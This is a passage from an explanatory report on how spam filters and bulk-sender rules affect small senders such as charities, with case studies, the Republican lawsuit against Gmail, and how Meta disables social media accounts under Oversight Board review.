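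Hager and Petrlic found a second cause that mostly affects large organisations. Companies prove to online services that they own a domain by adding text records to its DNS entry, where the SPF record is also stored. Adobe's domain had 69 text records, 67 of them for this purpose. When Hager and Petrlic added similar records to one of their own domains, its SPF errors doubled.

A food bank is unlikely to have dozens of these records, but the key-length problem could affect it. Google recommends 2,048-bit keys, and a small sender that follows this advice and uses Amazon's DNS could fail about one in twelve DKIM checks at Microsoft. Those emails can still pass DMARC if the sender has a working SPF record, because DMARC needs only one of the two checks to pass. But newsletter services often use their own domain for bounces, so SPF authenticates the service's domain instead of the food bank's,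 and DMARC depends on DKIM alone. The reports that providers send to domain owners gave no reason for the rejections.

Microsoft has acknowledged at least one other fault. In an undated notice on its site for senders, it said it was investigating an issue that might cause it to temporarily reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates.

### Reputation, shared or missing

Mail from a sender that passes the identity checks can still be blocked if the provider doesn't trust the sender, and much of that trust depends on past behaviour. Gmail rates the reputation of domains and IP addresses as bad, low, medium or high. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, Gmail almost always rejects mail from a "bad" sender or marks it as spam, and rarely marks mail from a "high" one as spam. Yahoo considers the reputation of the IP address, the domain, the links in the message and the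 wider network the address belongs to. It says it doesn't usually send mail to spam for poor reputation alone, but does when there are other problems too, such as disguised links.

Most small organisations, including the food bank, send email from an IP address they share with other customers of the same service. Google says that any sender's activity on a shared address affects the reputation of everyone using it. If a company selling fake watches joins the service and sends spam for a week, the food bank's newsletter may go to spam even though nothing about it has changed. Gmail also limits how much mail it accepts from each address in a given period, and once the address reaches its limit, every domain using it has to wait.

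Sharing an IP address also has advantages, since a well-run service removes spammers quickly and the good behaviour of its other customers helps the food bank. If the food bank rents its own address instead, nobody else can damage its reputation, but the address has no reputation at first. Google advises new senders to start with a few messages to their most interested readers and increase slowly, because a sudden jump in volume can delay messages or harm the sender's reputation. Yahoo warns that a spike can make a sender's account look hijacked.

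This advice is hard for an occasional sender to follow. A sender that starts with 500 messages and increases each mailing by half passes 5,000 on its seventh mailing, which takes a week if it mails daily and half a year if it mails monthly. The gap may be wider in practice, because Google says that daily senders can increase their volume faster than weekly ones.

### Content and complaints

Filters also examine the message. Google warns against hidden text, misleading subject lines and display names such as "URGENT REQUEST" or "Last chance". A fundraiser could easily choose such a display name in December. According to Spamhaus, a message's links and wording can get it rejected outright or sent to the spam folder.

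Recipients' actions strongly affect spam filtering. Gmail is less likely to mark a message as spam if the sender is in the recipient's contacts, and more likely to if people have often reported the sender. A donor who has lost interest in a food bank's newsletter may report it as spam because that is easier than finding the unsubscribe link. Gmail then counts the report against the food bank, even though the donor once asked for the newsletter.

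Google tells senders to keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. If 1,500 copies of the newsletter reach Gmail inboxes, two complaints take the rate above 0.1% and five take it above 0.3%. Small senders are therefore more likely to exceed the limits by chance. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 2,000 chance of complaining, half the lower limit. A retailer that mails 1.5 million people would get about 750 complaints each time and stay well under 0.1%. The food bank would usually get none or one, but about one mailing in six would bring two or more. Google calculates the rate daily and mentions no allowance for small numbers, although its filters may make one.

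The complaint rate can also be misleadingly low. Google counts complaints only about messages that reached the inbox, so if Gmail starts sending most of the newsletter to spam, fewer people can complain and the rate falls. Google warns that a drop to zero can mean this has happened. A sender can therefore be well within the limit because its mail is going to spam. Donors who find the newsletter in their spam folder can correct the mistake by marking it as "not spam".

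### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. A single large appeal can be enough to cross the 5,000-message threshold.

| | Google (personal Gmail accounts) | Yahoo | Microsoft (Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | Anyone who sends a "significant volume"; Yahoo won't give a number | Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day |
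| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC (SPF or DKIM for smaller senders) | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% | No figure in its FAQs, but it may delay mail from domains with a high rate | Not part of the bulk-sender rule |
| One-click unsubscribe | Required for marketing and subscription mail | Required for promotional mail | Not part of the bulk-sender rule |

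Google counts all mail from the same main domain together, even if it comes from different subdomains. If a food bank sends 2,500 newsletters and 2,500 event invitations on one day, even once, Google classes it as a bulk sender, and it must meet the bulk rules from then on. Yahoo counts forged messages when it assesses a domain's volume, so a spammer who impersonates the food bank could help push it into Yahoo's bulk category.

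One-click unsubscribe lets a mail program show its own unsubscribe button, which removes the reader from the mailing list without a visit to a website. Google and Yahoo both expect senders to act on these requests within two days. Gmail doesn't automatically reject marketing mail that lacks the button, but Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements, including one-click unsubscribe. It points other senders to a troubleshooting tool. A bulk sender whose complaint rate is above 0.3% also can't get this help until the rate has stayed below that limit for seven consecutive days.

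Gmail added no new requirements for senders in 2026, but senders who fail to meet the existing ones face a greater risk of rejection. On 3 November 2025 Google warned that Gmail would step up action against mail that breaks its rules, including temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that the requirements had not changed. Google's FAQ still carried the same notice in August 2026, and the most recent addition Google lists, the requirement for encrypted connections, dates from December 2023.

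Microsoft announced its authentication rules for bulk mail on 2 April 2025 and changed the penalty later that month, before the rules took effect (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*). Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that fails the rules goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the bounce message that rejected senders receive.

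### What the sender finds out

After these checks, the provider puts the newsletter in the inbox or the spam folder, delays it, or rejects it. For a delay, the provider returns a temporary error code, and the sending server normally tries again later. A delay does little harm to a newsletter, but a reminder about an event that evening could arrive too late. A rejected message is returned with a permanent error code and usually a reason, but the sender gets no code or reason when a message goes to the spam folder.

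If Gmail sends a food bank's newsletter to spam, a donor can still find it, but the food bank won't know to tell anyone to look there. If Gmail rejects the newsletter, the donor can't find it, but the food bank can learn why from the bounce message and fix the problem. Google's tougher enforcement therefore does less harm to senders that read their bounce messages and know how to edit a DNS record than to those that don't, which may include charities run by volunteers.

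Newsletter services' statistics can hide the problem. "Delivered" usually means only that the recipient's server accepted the message, as Validity's *2026 Benchmark Report* (2026) explains, and services calculate it by subtracting bounces from messages sent. If 80 of the food bank's 4,000 newsletters bounce, the service reports that it delivered 98%, even if Gmail put all of the 1,500 copies it received in spam.

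Google's free Postmaster Tools show senders their complaint rate, reputation and delivery errors. But Google may leave out data to protect users' privacy on days when a sender's volume is low, so a food bank that sends 1,500 messages to Gmail once a month may see little or no data. Yahoo sends a report each time a user marks a message as spam, if the sender or its newsletter service has signed up. These reports don't cover decisions by Yahoo's filter.

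*Bounce in the Wild* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) examines delivery failures across a large email provider. The share of mail that bounces is not a false positive rate, because some bounced messages are spam or go to addresses that no longer exist, and legitimate messages that land in the spam folder aren't counted. To calculate the false positive rate, researchers would need to know which of the missing messages people wanted. Hager and Petrlic came closer, because they wrote every message themselves and knew that each one met the rules. But they tested only two providers, using six domains and one sending server, so their error rates can't be applied to email as a whole.

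## Do small senders and nonprofits lose more to spam filters than large ones?

Charities lose a lot of email to spam filters, but the published figures don't show that they lose more than other senders, or that small charities lose more than large ones. EveryAction, which sells fundraising and email software to nonprofits, estimated that 24% of nonprofits' fundraising emails went to spam in 2017, costing each organisation $30,000 on average, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018). Validity, which sells email deliverability tools, reported in 2023 that over 16% of nonprofit email went to spam or never arrived. Its 2025 report had no figure for nonprofits, as Nonprofit Marketing Guide notes, but found that about one in six legitimate marketing emails of all kinds missed the inbox. By these figures, charities do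 about as well as other senders, though the two Validity reports cover different years.

Both companies sell remedies for the problem they measure. Such companies usually measure spam placement with seed accounts, test mailboxes they open at each email provider. The sender adds the test addresses to its mailing list, and the company checks which folder each copy reaches. Nobody reads the mail in a seed account, so a filter that learns from readers' behaviour may sort it differently from mail sent to a donor who opens every issue.

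Mail that lands in spam wasn't necessarily filtered by mistake either. Recipients probably no longer wanted some of the mail in EveryAction's 24%, and neither company reports a false positive rate.

The headline loss of $30,000 seems to describe a charity with about 100,000 addresses. EveryAction estimated that each 1% of mail sent to spam costs $1,225.73 per 100,000 addresses, which comes to $29,418 at 24%. For the food bank with 4,000 donors, the same arithmetic gives about $1,180. Both figures assume that people whose mail goes to spam would have given as much as everyone else. If filters mostly hide mail to people who had been ignoring it, the true loss is smaller.

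### Large lists can do worse

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More People See Charities' Emails After Groups Pare Address Lists* (2014), David Leichtman of Salsa Labs, which helps charities send email, said that deliverability gets worse as lists get larger and less active. Experts told the Chronicle that charities with a few thousand addresses seemed to escape email providers' notice. The Ohio Environmental Council kept its list below 12,500 addresses to avoid a higher fee. It rarely removed anyone and, according to its tracking service, had never had a delivery problem.

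The same article covers a much larger sender, the United States Fund for Unicef. Gmail was sending all of its messages to spam, and Yahoo up to 90%. The charity removed the 850,000 people on its list of 1.6 million who hadn't opened a message in a year, and 95% of its emails then reached inboxes. If the people it removed no longer wanted the mail, filtering it was correct for more than half the list. But Gmail had also hidden the mail from all its users among the other 750,000, many of whom had been reading it.

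Opening an email is an imperfect sign of wanting it. Jodi Segal of the Ohio Environmental Council said that donors and legislators may think well of the group when they see its name in their inbox, even if they don't read the message. People also can't open mail they never see, so once a filter moves a newsletter to spam, its readers appear to have lost interest. *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, Gallagher's article for IBM, quotes a specialist who says that casinos and betting sites often have excellent deliverability because their subscribers open so much of their mail.

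These anecdotes predate the bulk-sender rules, and they point the opposite way from the problems described earlier, where a small sender can exceed a complaint limit by chance and takes months to build a reputation. A small sender can also be blocked for sending too little mail. Coinerella's *Don't host email yourself* (2026) describes a startup that sent login codes through a professional service, from an IP address no other customer used. A large German provider rejected the codes because the address hadn't sent it enough mail recently.

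Being small helps senders with one problem and hurts them with another, and none of these sources measures which effect is larger. To test the claim about frequency, researchers would have to send wanted mail from small and large senders and compare how much of it lands in spam.

### The cost of compliance per message

The evidence on severity is stronger, partly because much of the work of staying out of spam, such as setting up authentication, cleaning the list, watching the complaint rate and finding out what went wrong after a block, costs about the same for any sender. The example below compares a charity that sends 2,000 emails a month with a retailer that sends 20 million. Its hours and prices are assumptions, and they leave out the ordinary cost of sending mail.

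| | 2,000 emails a month | 20 million emails a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails a year | 24,000 | 240 million |
| Staff time in a normal year | 10 hours at $40: $400 | 2,000 hours at $60: $120,000 |
| Monitoring tools and fees | $120 | $80,000 |
| Cost per email, normal year | 2.2 cents | 0.08 cents |
| Extra cost of one serious block | 40 hours: $1,600 | 200 hours and an agency: $62,000 |
| Cost per email, year with a block | 8.8 cents | 0.11 cents |

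The small charity pays about 26 times as much per email as the large sender in a normal year, and about 80 times as much in a year with a serious block. Different assumptions would change the ratio, but the charity would still pay more. To match the charity's cost per email, the large sender would have to spend $5.2 million a year on compliance.

The charity's ten hours already reflect that fewer of Google's rules apply to it, because it sends too little email to count as a bulk sender. Its newsletter service may handle some of the remaining requirements.

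EveryAction's figures imply that email raises charities roughly $1.23 per address per year. At that rate, a charity that writes to 2,000 people once a month would raise about $2,450 a year and spend 21% of it on compliance. A serious block would raise that share to 86%, before counting lost donations. A sender that wrote to 20 million people once a month and raised money at the same rate would spend less than 1% of its income on compliance. The average charity in EveryAction's study sent about 21 fundraising emails a month, so one that writes monthly may raise less than this and lose a larger share of its income to these costs. Volunteers may do the work for free, but then they have less time for the charity's other work.

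### Four blocked senders

Before a 2026 fundraising campaign, Font Awesome, a company of just over 20 people that makes icons for websites, discovered that Gmail had been sending its emails to spam. About 90% of its mailing list used Gmail. Its email service gave it a reputation score of 99%, but Gmail scores senders separately. In its post *We have a 99% email reputation. Gmail disagrees*, the company says it prefers to email only when it has news, every couple of months, and that Gmail penalises this. Most firms that could help were too expensive. When it published the post, it was still removing old addresses and asking readers to check their spam folders.

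OutVoice, a payment platform for freelancers with four employees, had a similar problem after it bought Study Hall, a newsletter with about 50,000 subscribers. The newsletter's open rate fell from around 80% to 10%, and Gallagher reports that some copies carried phishing warnings. Issa Diao, a co-founder, filled in Google's appeal form but never got a clear answer. The newsletter started reaching inboxes again after three or four months, and OutVoice never found out why.

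Gallagher also describes Bouncer, a company that manages mailing lists. Bouncer traced its own trouble to a quiet summer followed by a burst of holiday mail from new IP addresses. It hired an outside agency, could write to its customers again within two or three weeks, and returned to its usual volume after a few months. Bouncer could afford expert help, but it also had a cause it could identify and fix, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much the money helped. According to Gallagher, Google has since stopped showing senders their reputation ratings in Postmaster Tools, which makes problems harder to diagnose.

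In the third case, the block was short but its effects lasted for weeks. The Open Source Geospatial Foundation (OSGeo), a nonprofit that supports free mapping software, runs hundreds of mailing lists for volunteers. One of its IP addresses was on a blocklist from 5 to 12 December 2025, according to messages in *Lost emails on gdal-dev* (Rouault, 2025). An administrator thought it might have been a Spamhaus list, and the seven days match the time Spamhaus took to remove the test servers in the study by Li and colleagues. During the listing, members' mail servers refused OSGeo's messages, and the mailing-list software disabled the addresses that kept bouncing. Experts advise senders to remove such addresses promptly.

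Nobody told members of an OSGeo developers' list that their addresses had been disabled. One member, who had received nothing from the list since 5 December, reported the problem on 23 January. That morning Jeff McKenna, one of the list's administrators, found hundreds of disabled addresses and reset them by hand, without knowing which had really stopped working (McKenna, 2026, *Mailing List Issues*). McKenna blamed a change of mail host, although *Mail Server will have a downtime* (2025) shows that OSGeo had planned the move for September. In a message passed on in *List changes, missing Mails* (Duivenvoorde, 2020), McKenna described spending a whole day on an earlier blocklisting and said that nobody else seemed to be working on it.

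LWN, a news site about Linux, had the quickest recovery. In January 2026 it noticed that MXroute, an email host, was blocking its mail and that only MXroute's customers could report a problem. It published *A note for MXroute users* to tell readers why their newsletters had stopped. Someone from MXroute saw the note and fixed the block, and by the evening of 15 January LWN was resending its weekly edition. According to the comments under dskoll (2026), in *Mail*, MXroute also made a donation to pay for the time LWN had lost.

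LWN's editor said the site had had its own block of addresses for years, in reply to a reader who suggested that its server company was to blame because the company's shared addresses have a bad reputation (exchange beginning with grawity, 2026, in *Fixed*).

LWN was no larger a customer of MXroute than OutVoice was of Google, but many of its readers run mail servers, and MXroute was small enough to read their comments. Other small senders have also reached a person at firms other than Google. The German provider that blocked the startup's login codes first advised the startup to use a professional mail service, which it was already doing, but agreed to reset the startup's reputation after a day of emails. A member of a Linux users' group in Ottawa reported in *Blacklisting* (2025) that Yahoo removed an address from its internal blocklist within about 24 hours of being asked. An LWN reader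 who manages mail for a tiny internet provider said that Microsoft sometimes replies and Google does not.

These are only a few stories, and people with a grievance are more likely to write one. Still, Google's filters matter most to many American senders, since three-quarters of American email users use Google, according to Gallagher.

### Do big providers push out small ones?

Some people run their own mail servers instead of using newsletter services, as Carlos Fenollosa did for 23 years before giving up. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) argues that a few large companies now decide whose mail gets through. Fenollosa had set up every authentication standard and used the same IP address for ten years without sending spam, yet large providers deleted the mail without a bounce or a warning. Fenollosa says that they refuse whole ranges of addresses to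 save the cost of examining each message, and that they benefit when frustrated people move to their services.

Fenollosa accuses the large providers of shutting out small mail servers on purpose to stifle competition, but withdraws the accusation in a footnote as an exaggerated conspiracy theory, while insisting that email has become anti-competitive. The remaining claim is about effects, and it is easier to defend. Filters favour senders with a long history and steady volume, which large providers have and new servers lack, so strict filtering steers people towards large providers whether or not anyone intends it.

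Other operators report less trouble, including Jay Ashworth, who said on a mailing list for network engineers that a mail server had run for six or seven years on a rented machine with no technical problems. In the same discussion, however, Shankland (2023) compared asking a major provider to unblock an address to "howling into the wind". In *SMTP servers* (2025), a contributor to a Debian mailing list who had run mail servers since the last century now agrees with the usual advice not to. The contributor kept the server but paid a small British internet provider with a good reputation to deliver outgoing mail, and called the change a success. LWN still runs its own servers, partly for control over notifications, but in *Forwarding services* an editor who writes as daroc (2026) says it may one day have to pay someone else to deliver its mail.

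Neither the people who gave up hosting their own email nor those whose servers work are a fair sample. The first group has a reason to write about it, and the second may not know how much of its mail lands in spam, a point Coinerella makes against self-hosting.

Large firms also block one another. In 2025 Microsoft's filter flagged many emails from Gmail as spam, and in 2024 Gmail mistakenly blocked some Outlook addresses, according to Gallagher. Spamhaus listed the network engineers' mailing list in August 2025 but had removed it by the next morning, Fields (2025) reported. John (2025) called such mistakes rare. Spamhaus puts its false positive rate at 0.02%, which outsiders can't easily check. These cases and figures fit careless or cautious filtering better than a plan against small rivals. To show a plan, one would need evidence that providers treat mail from independent servers more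 harshly than equally risky mail from large companies, and Fenollosa offers none.

Fenollosa's remedies would help small senders whatever the motive for blocking them. Blocks would start at ten minutes, grow longer with each offence, and apply to one address but not its neighbours. Providers would send a daily notice of the mail they had deleted. A legitimate operator could clear its name by completing paperwork or paying a fee, on the theory that spammers wouldn't bother.

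### Paying to get past the filter

Charities had already fought over such a fee in 2006. AOL and Yahoo planned to let senders pay a company called Goodmail to have their messages skip the spam filters and arrive in the inbox with a symbol marking them as genuine. Commercial senders would pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters* (2006).

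Charging senders a fee to bypass the filter has some economic logic. A cent per message is trivial for a charity that writes to 2,000 people but ruinous for a spammer who writes to 200 million. The fee also makes the sender a customer, which gives the provider a reason to avoid wrongly blocking its mail. But a provider that sells a way around its filter makes more money when the filter is hard to get through, and senders who can't pay still have to get through it.

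In March 2006, a coalition of nonprofits, political groups, unions and small businesses launched a petition against the plan and won concessions. AOL offered nonprofits with good practices a free route that it described as equivalent, and said it would pay their sign-up fees with outside services that vouch for senders. Goodmail waived its charges to nonprofits for 2006 and cut the price after that to 0.04 cents per message. At that rate, the charity in the table above would have paid less than $10 a year, far less than the value of its staff time.

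Goodmail also offered annual prices, which were higher per message for small senders. A nonprofit that sent 100,000 messages a year would pay $250, or 0.25 cents each, while one that sent 10 million would pay $4,000, or 0.04 cents each. Madeline Stanionis, a fundraising consultant, thought the price mattered less than the paperwork. She said small charities would need an experienced vendor to qualify for AOL's free route, and such vendors are expensive.

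Joli Golden of United Jewish Communities objected to paying anything to send mail that people had asked to receive. The American Red Cross saw it differently because criminals had been impersonating it and donors had become afraid to open its real appeals. It planned a year-long trial in which half of its supporters at participating providers would get certified messages and the other half ordinary ones. For the Red Cross, the fee bought protection from fraud, which a little-known food bank needs less.

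In 2003 AOL blocked mail from the company that sent a daily commentary for Prison Fellowship Ministries, a charity with 60,000 subscribers. Up to 36,000 of them missed at least one issue between November and March, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Say Legitimate Mailings Have Been Blocked by Spam Filters* (2003). The charity solved the problem only by switching to another mailing company.

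### The Republican Party and Gmail

The best-known complaint about spam filters in the United States comes from a powerful sender. Republicans have said for years that Gmail hides their fundraising emails while letting Democrats' through, and they often cite *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study from North Carolina State University. The study opened 102 accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 elections, and collected 318,108 emails over five months. In the 66 accounts left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam and 8.2% of those from left-wing candidates. Outlook marked 95.8% of left-wing and 75.4% of right-wing emails as spam, and Yahoo also marked a larger share of left-wing emails.

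The gap at Gmail is very large, but we can't tell from the study how much of it was error. Every account had signed up for the mail, but no real person wanted it, and Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want. Gmail also marked a larger share of each side's mail as spam in weeks when that side sent more, which suggests that sending habits had some effect.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google over Gmail's spam filter in October 2022. Google spokesman José Castañeda replied that the company doesn't filter by political affiliation and that its filters "reflect users' actions" (Fortune, 2022). Goldman (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* that the party misrepresented a university study so badly that the study's own researchers objected. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint in 2023.

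A federal judge threw out the Republican National Committee's lawsuit against Google, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in January 2026. *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) found that Google had no special relationship with the RNC under California law, because Google filters mail as a service to Gmail users and the RNC wasn't one. The judges added that making Google owe senders a duty of care could deter useful filtering, and that this risk outweighed the limited harm in the case. The ruling sets no precedent, but its reasoning would apply to almost any excluded sender, including a food bank that brought the same claims.

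Meanwhile the party had found another route, through the Federal Trade Commission. On 28 August 2025 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the head of Google's parent company, warning that partisan filtering might break consumer-protection law and lead to an investigation. Google replied that its filters apply equally to all senders, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

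Spam experts in Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) instead say that emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, get blocked more because its methods are spammier than those of ActBlue, the Democratic one. WinRed mail was hitting spamtraps at about four times the rate of ActBlue mail, a figure repeated even in the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, an opinion piece hostile to Google. Spamtraps are good evidence here because they are addresses that never sign up for mailing lists, and they catch mail regardless of the sender's politics. But many campaigns use WinRed, so a careful local candidate whose emails link to it may have them blocked because of other campaigns' careless sending.

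University researchers Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that filtering at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during two periods of 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). That is $823 per lost donation, which seems too high for a first online gift unless the total includes later gifts from the same donors. The estimate also does not show whether the filters were wrong.

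In August 2026 Google announced a programme for verified political senders, which began on 8 September. Candidates, parties and political committees must pass identity checks and keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Averaging over two weeks should help small campaigns most, because a couple of complaints on one day could otherwise push them over the limit.

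It isn't clear how much Gmail's Verified Sender Program helps. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), first published by the New York Times, describes it as an easier way past the spam filter. Cocito's *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (2026), written for a company that supplies Democratic campaigns, tells clients that it isn't an allowlist and doesn't guarantee that emails reach the inbox. In the Inquirer article, Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, said Google appeared to be giving in to Republican pressure, while Google said it wanted to provide long-term clarity for campaigns and users.

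Google admits only senders registered with the Federal Election Commission or with a state or local election authority, so a food bank can't join no matter how few of its donors complain.

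## How do people lose accounts without breaking the rules?

Someone who loses a social media account loses its followers, messages and photos, and often the easiest way to tell people what happened. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes in detail how Meta disables accounts. The decision, dated 4 June, was the Board's first on permanently disabling a user's account.

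### Strikes and instant bans

For most violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike to the account. It permanently disables the account once strikes reach a threshold, and severe strikes have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year, and for most violations Meta doesn't add one if the post is more than 90 days old.

Meta can disable an account over a single post if it considers the violation egregious. Its examples include child sexual exploitation, threats that create a real risk of physical harm, and some dealing in high-risk drugs. Meta told the Board that it decides these cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board thought those factors were so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

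Facebook's penalties get longer as a user's strikes add up. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike usually brings only a warning, and the next five restrict particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and later ones for 30 days. But Meta's *Disabling accounts* says 30-day restrictions can begin after five strikes. The Board pointed out this contradiction, which leaves a user with six strikes unable to tell whether a seventh would bring a restriction of one day or 30.

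Meta also counts strikes on Instagram, but it told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts there for breaking its rules. It only blocks them from broadcasting live for a set time, and only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. A user with 300 followers can therefore go from warnings to a permanent ban without a temporary penalty that has any effect. The Board suggested temporarily making accounts read-only. That would also limit the damage when Meta is wrong, because a mistaken suspension would end by itself.

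### Misread posts

Requiring several strikes protects users against random mistakes. Suppose Meta wrongly removes one ordinary post in 10,000 and adds a strike each time. Someone who posts 500 times a year would get a wrongful strike about once in 20 years, and would almost never get ten in the same year.

Filters also make the same mistake repeatedly, and strike systems don't protect against that. If a filter misreads 2% of close-up photographs of feathers, a birdwatcher who posts 500 of them a year will collect about ten strikes, while people who never post feathers will get none from this error. A commenter from Thailand told the Oversight Board that Meta banned a bird photography group in 2025 because its AI mistook feathers for something obscene. The commenter also said Meta had labelled a group of gamers a dangerous organisation because of the terms they used in their game. The comment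 doesn't name either group, so these stories are hard to check.

Instant bans have no safeguard even against random mistakes. If a system mistakes one innocent photo in ten million for child abuse and bans the owner without a human check, someone who posts 100 photos a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being banned each year. On a service with a billion such users, 10,000 innocent people a year would lose their accounts and be accused of child abuse.

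Users can also lose an account without posting anything. On its page about disabling accounts, Meta says it may act on "signals" such as liking or saving content that breaks its rules, or belonging to a group that it has removed under its more severe policies. Someone who joined a large group and stopped reading it could lose their account this way. Several people told the Board that Meta had banned them for interacting with content it had allowed on its platforms.

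### Hacked accounts

People can be banned without breaking the rules if a hacker takes over their account and posts prohibited material. A reviewer who looks only at the post will agree with the ban, because the post does violate the policy. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to ask who was using the account.

Meta's *Account Integrity* lets the company ask for more information to establish who owns a compromised account. Even so, some commenters told the Board that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took them over.

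Many people risk losing their accounts over what a hacker posts. Hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026, according to The Next Web. In June, *Instagram hack impacted more than 20,000 users* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave a lower figure for what seems to be the same attack. Presumably far fewer owners lose their accounts this way, because only some hackers go on to post banned material.

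### One ban leads to another

Meta's account integrity policy lets it disable any account with the same owner as a disabled one, any account created to get around a ban, and any account closely linked to a network of violators. These rules help stop banned scammers from returning within minutes, but they can also extend a mistaken ban to other accounts.

Suppose Meta wrongly disables a woman's personal account, then disables the new one she opens to ask for help. The second ban is correct under Meta's rules because she opened an account after a ban. If Meta audited the two decisions separately, it would find one mistake and one correct decision, although she had done nothing wrong before the first ban. Some of the people who wrote to the Board said they had lost new accounts this way.

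A business can lose its accounts when the person who runs it is banned. The commenter from Thailand said that when Meta bans a personal account, the owner can also lose Instagram, Threads, business pages and advertising accounts. A shop with one owner may manage all of these through a single personal profile. A large company can give several employees access, so a ban on one of them needn't lock out the others.

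### A correct ban that came late

The Board upheld the ban it reviewed. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but each restriction covered only live broadcasts, so the owner could keep posting.

Meta looked at the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. These contacts passed on her complaint, and Meta's reviewers removed a post that called her a "whore" but missed the bullseyes. After her contacts complained again, Meta found the threats and disabled the account. By then she had endured death threats and stalking, and had taken security measures that restricted her life. The Board concluded that a user without such contacts would have had no way to get help.

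Missed abuse can therefore also hurt weaker parties, as it hurt the scam victims described earlier. People like this journalist face serious danger. The Board cited a survey in which more than 40% of women journalists had suffered offline harm linked to online attacks, up from 20% in 2020.

The ruling can't show how often Meta's bans are wrong, because Meta chose which case to refer. The Board's charter and bylaws don't let it hear appeals from people who have lost accounts. It has received a great many complaints from such people since 2020, but the only ban it has examined in full was justified.

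### What 750 comments can show

The Board accepted comments for two weeks, until 3 February 2026, and received more than 750 that met its terms. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others couldn't appeal, or had their appeals rejected within moments. Board member Michael McConnell called the bans "not only inexplicable: unexplained", Poynter reports.

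We can't tell from the comments what share of bans are wrongful, or even set a minimum. All of these people chose to complain, and some may have broken the rules and denied it. Meta hasn't published its side of their cases. Many others who wrongly lost accounts will never have heard of the Board.

Users' reports are better evidence of what happens after a ban than of whether it was justified, because even a user who broke the rules can say accurately whether Meta gave a reason. The Oversight Board called many of the reports of instant rejections anecdotal, but took them seriously enough to set out principles for the whole industry. It said users should be able to see which rule they broke, even after losing the account, and to explain in writing why the ban is wrong. It also wants people to review difficult cases, because the system that made a mistake will probably repeat it on appeal. The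 principles don't bind Meta, and the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

According to an anonymous article on Political Bytes (2026), NBC Connecticut counted 77 similar complaints to NBC's network of stations in six months, and 17 of them (22%) involved accusations of child exploitation, abuse or nudity. Many of the people who complained said they had posted only harmless things, such as family photos, pictures of cars and artwork. The share of all bans that involve such accusations is probably lower than 22%, because people accused of these things have more reason to contact a television station than people banned for spam.

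### Two accounts in the New York Times

On 21 July 2026 the New York Times reported on several people who had lost accounts, including Camille Hanson and Athenia Rodney. Hanson's English-teaching business had close to a million followers. When Meta rejected her appeal, it told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't ask for another review. Her husband told the paper it was like someone shutting their shop overnight. The Next Web and Notebookcheck both describe the case, and neither reports that the couple got their accounts back.

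Rodney's group, JuneteenthNY, runs one of Brooklyn's largest celebrations of Juneteenth, the holiday on 19 June that marks the end of slavery in the United States. The group used its accounts to sell tickets, recruit volunteers, coordinate vendors, raise money and publish safety updates, according to FACT's *First Amendment Friday* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group Rodney takes part in. The business accounts were linked to Rodney's personal profile, so the restriction on her locked the organisation out as well.

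FACT reports that Meta disrupted the accounts repeatedly over several years, most severely in the weeks before Juneteenth. A wrongful ban would have been a nuisance in October, but in May it could undo much of the group's work for the year. On 8 May 2026, six weeks before the holiday, Rodney was still waiting for an answer. She had tried the Better Business Bureau and state consumer protection offices as well as the routes described earlier. Meta restored the accounts only after the Times stepped in.

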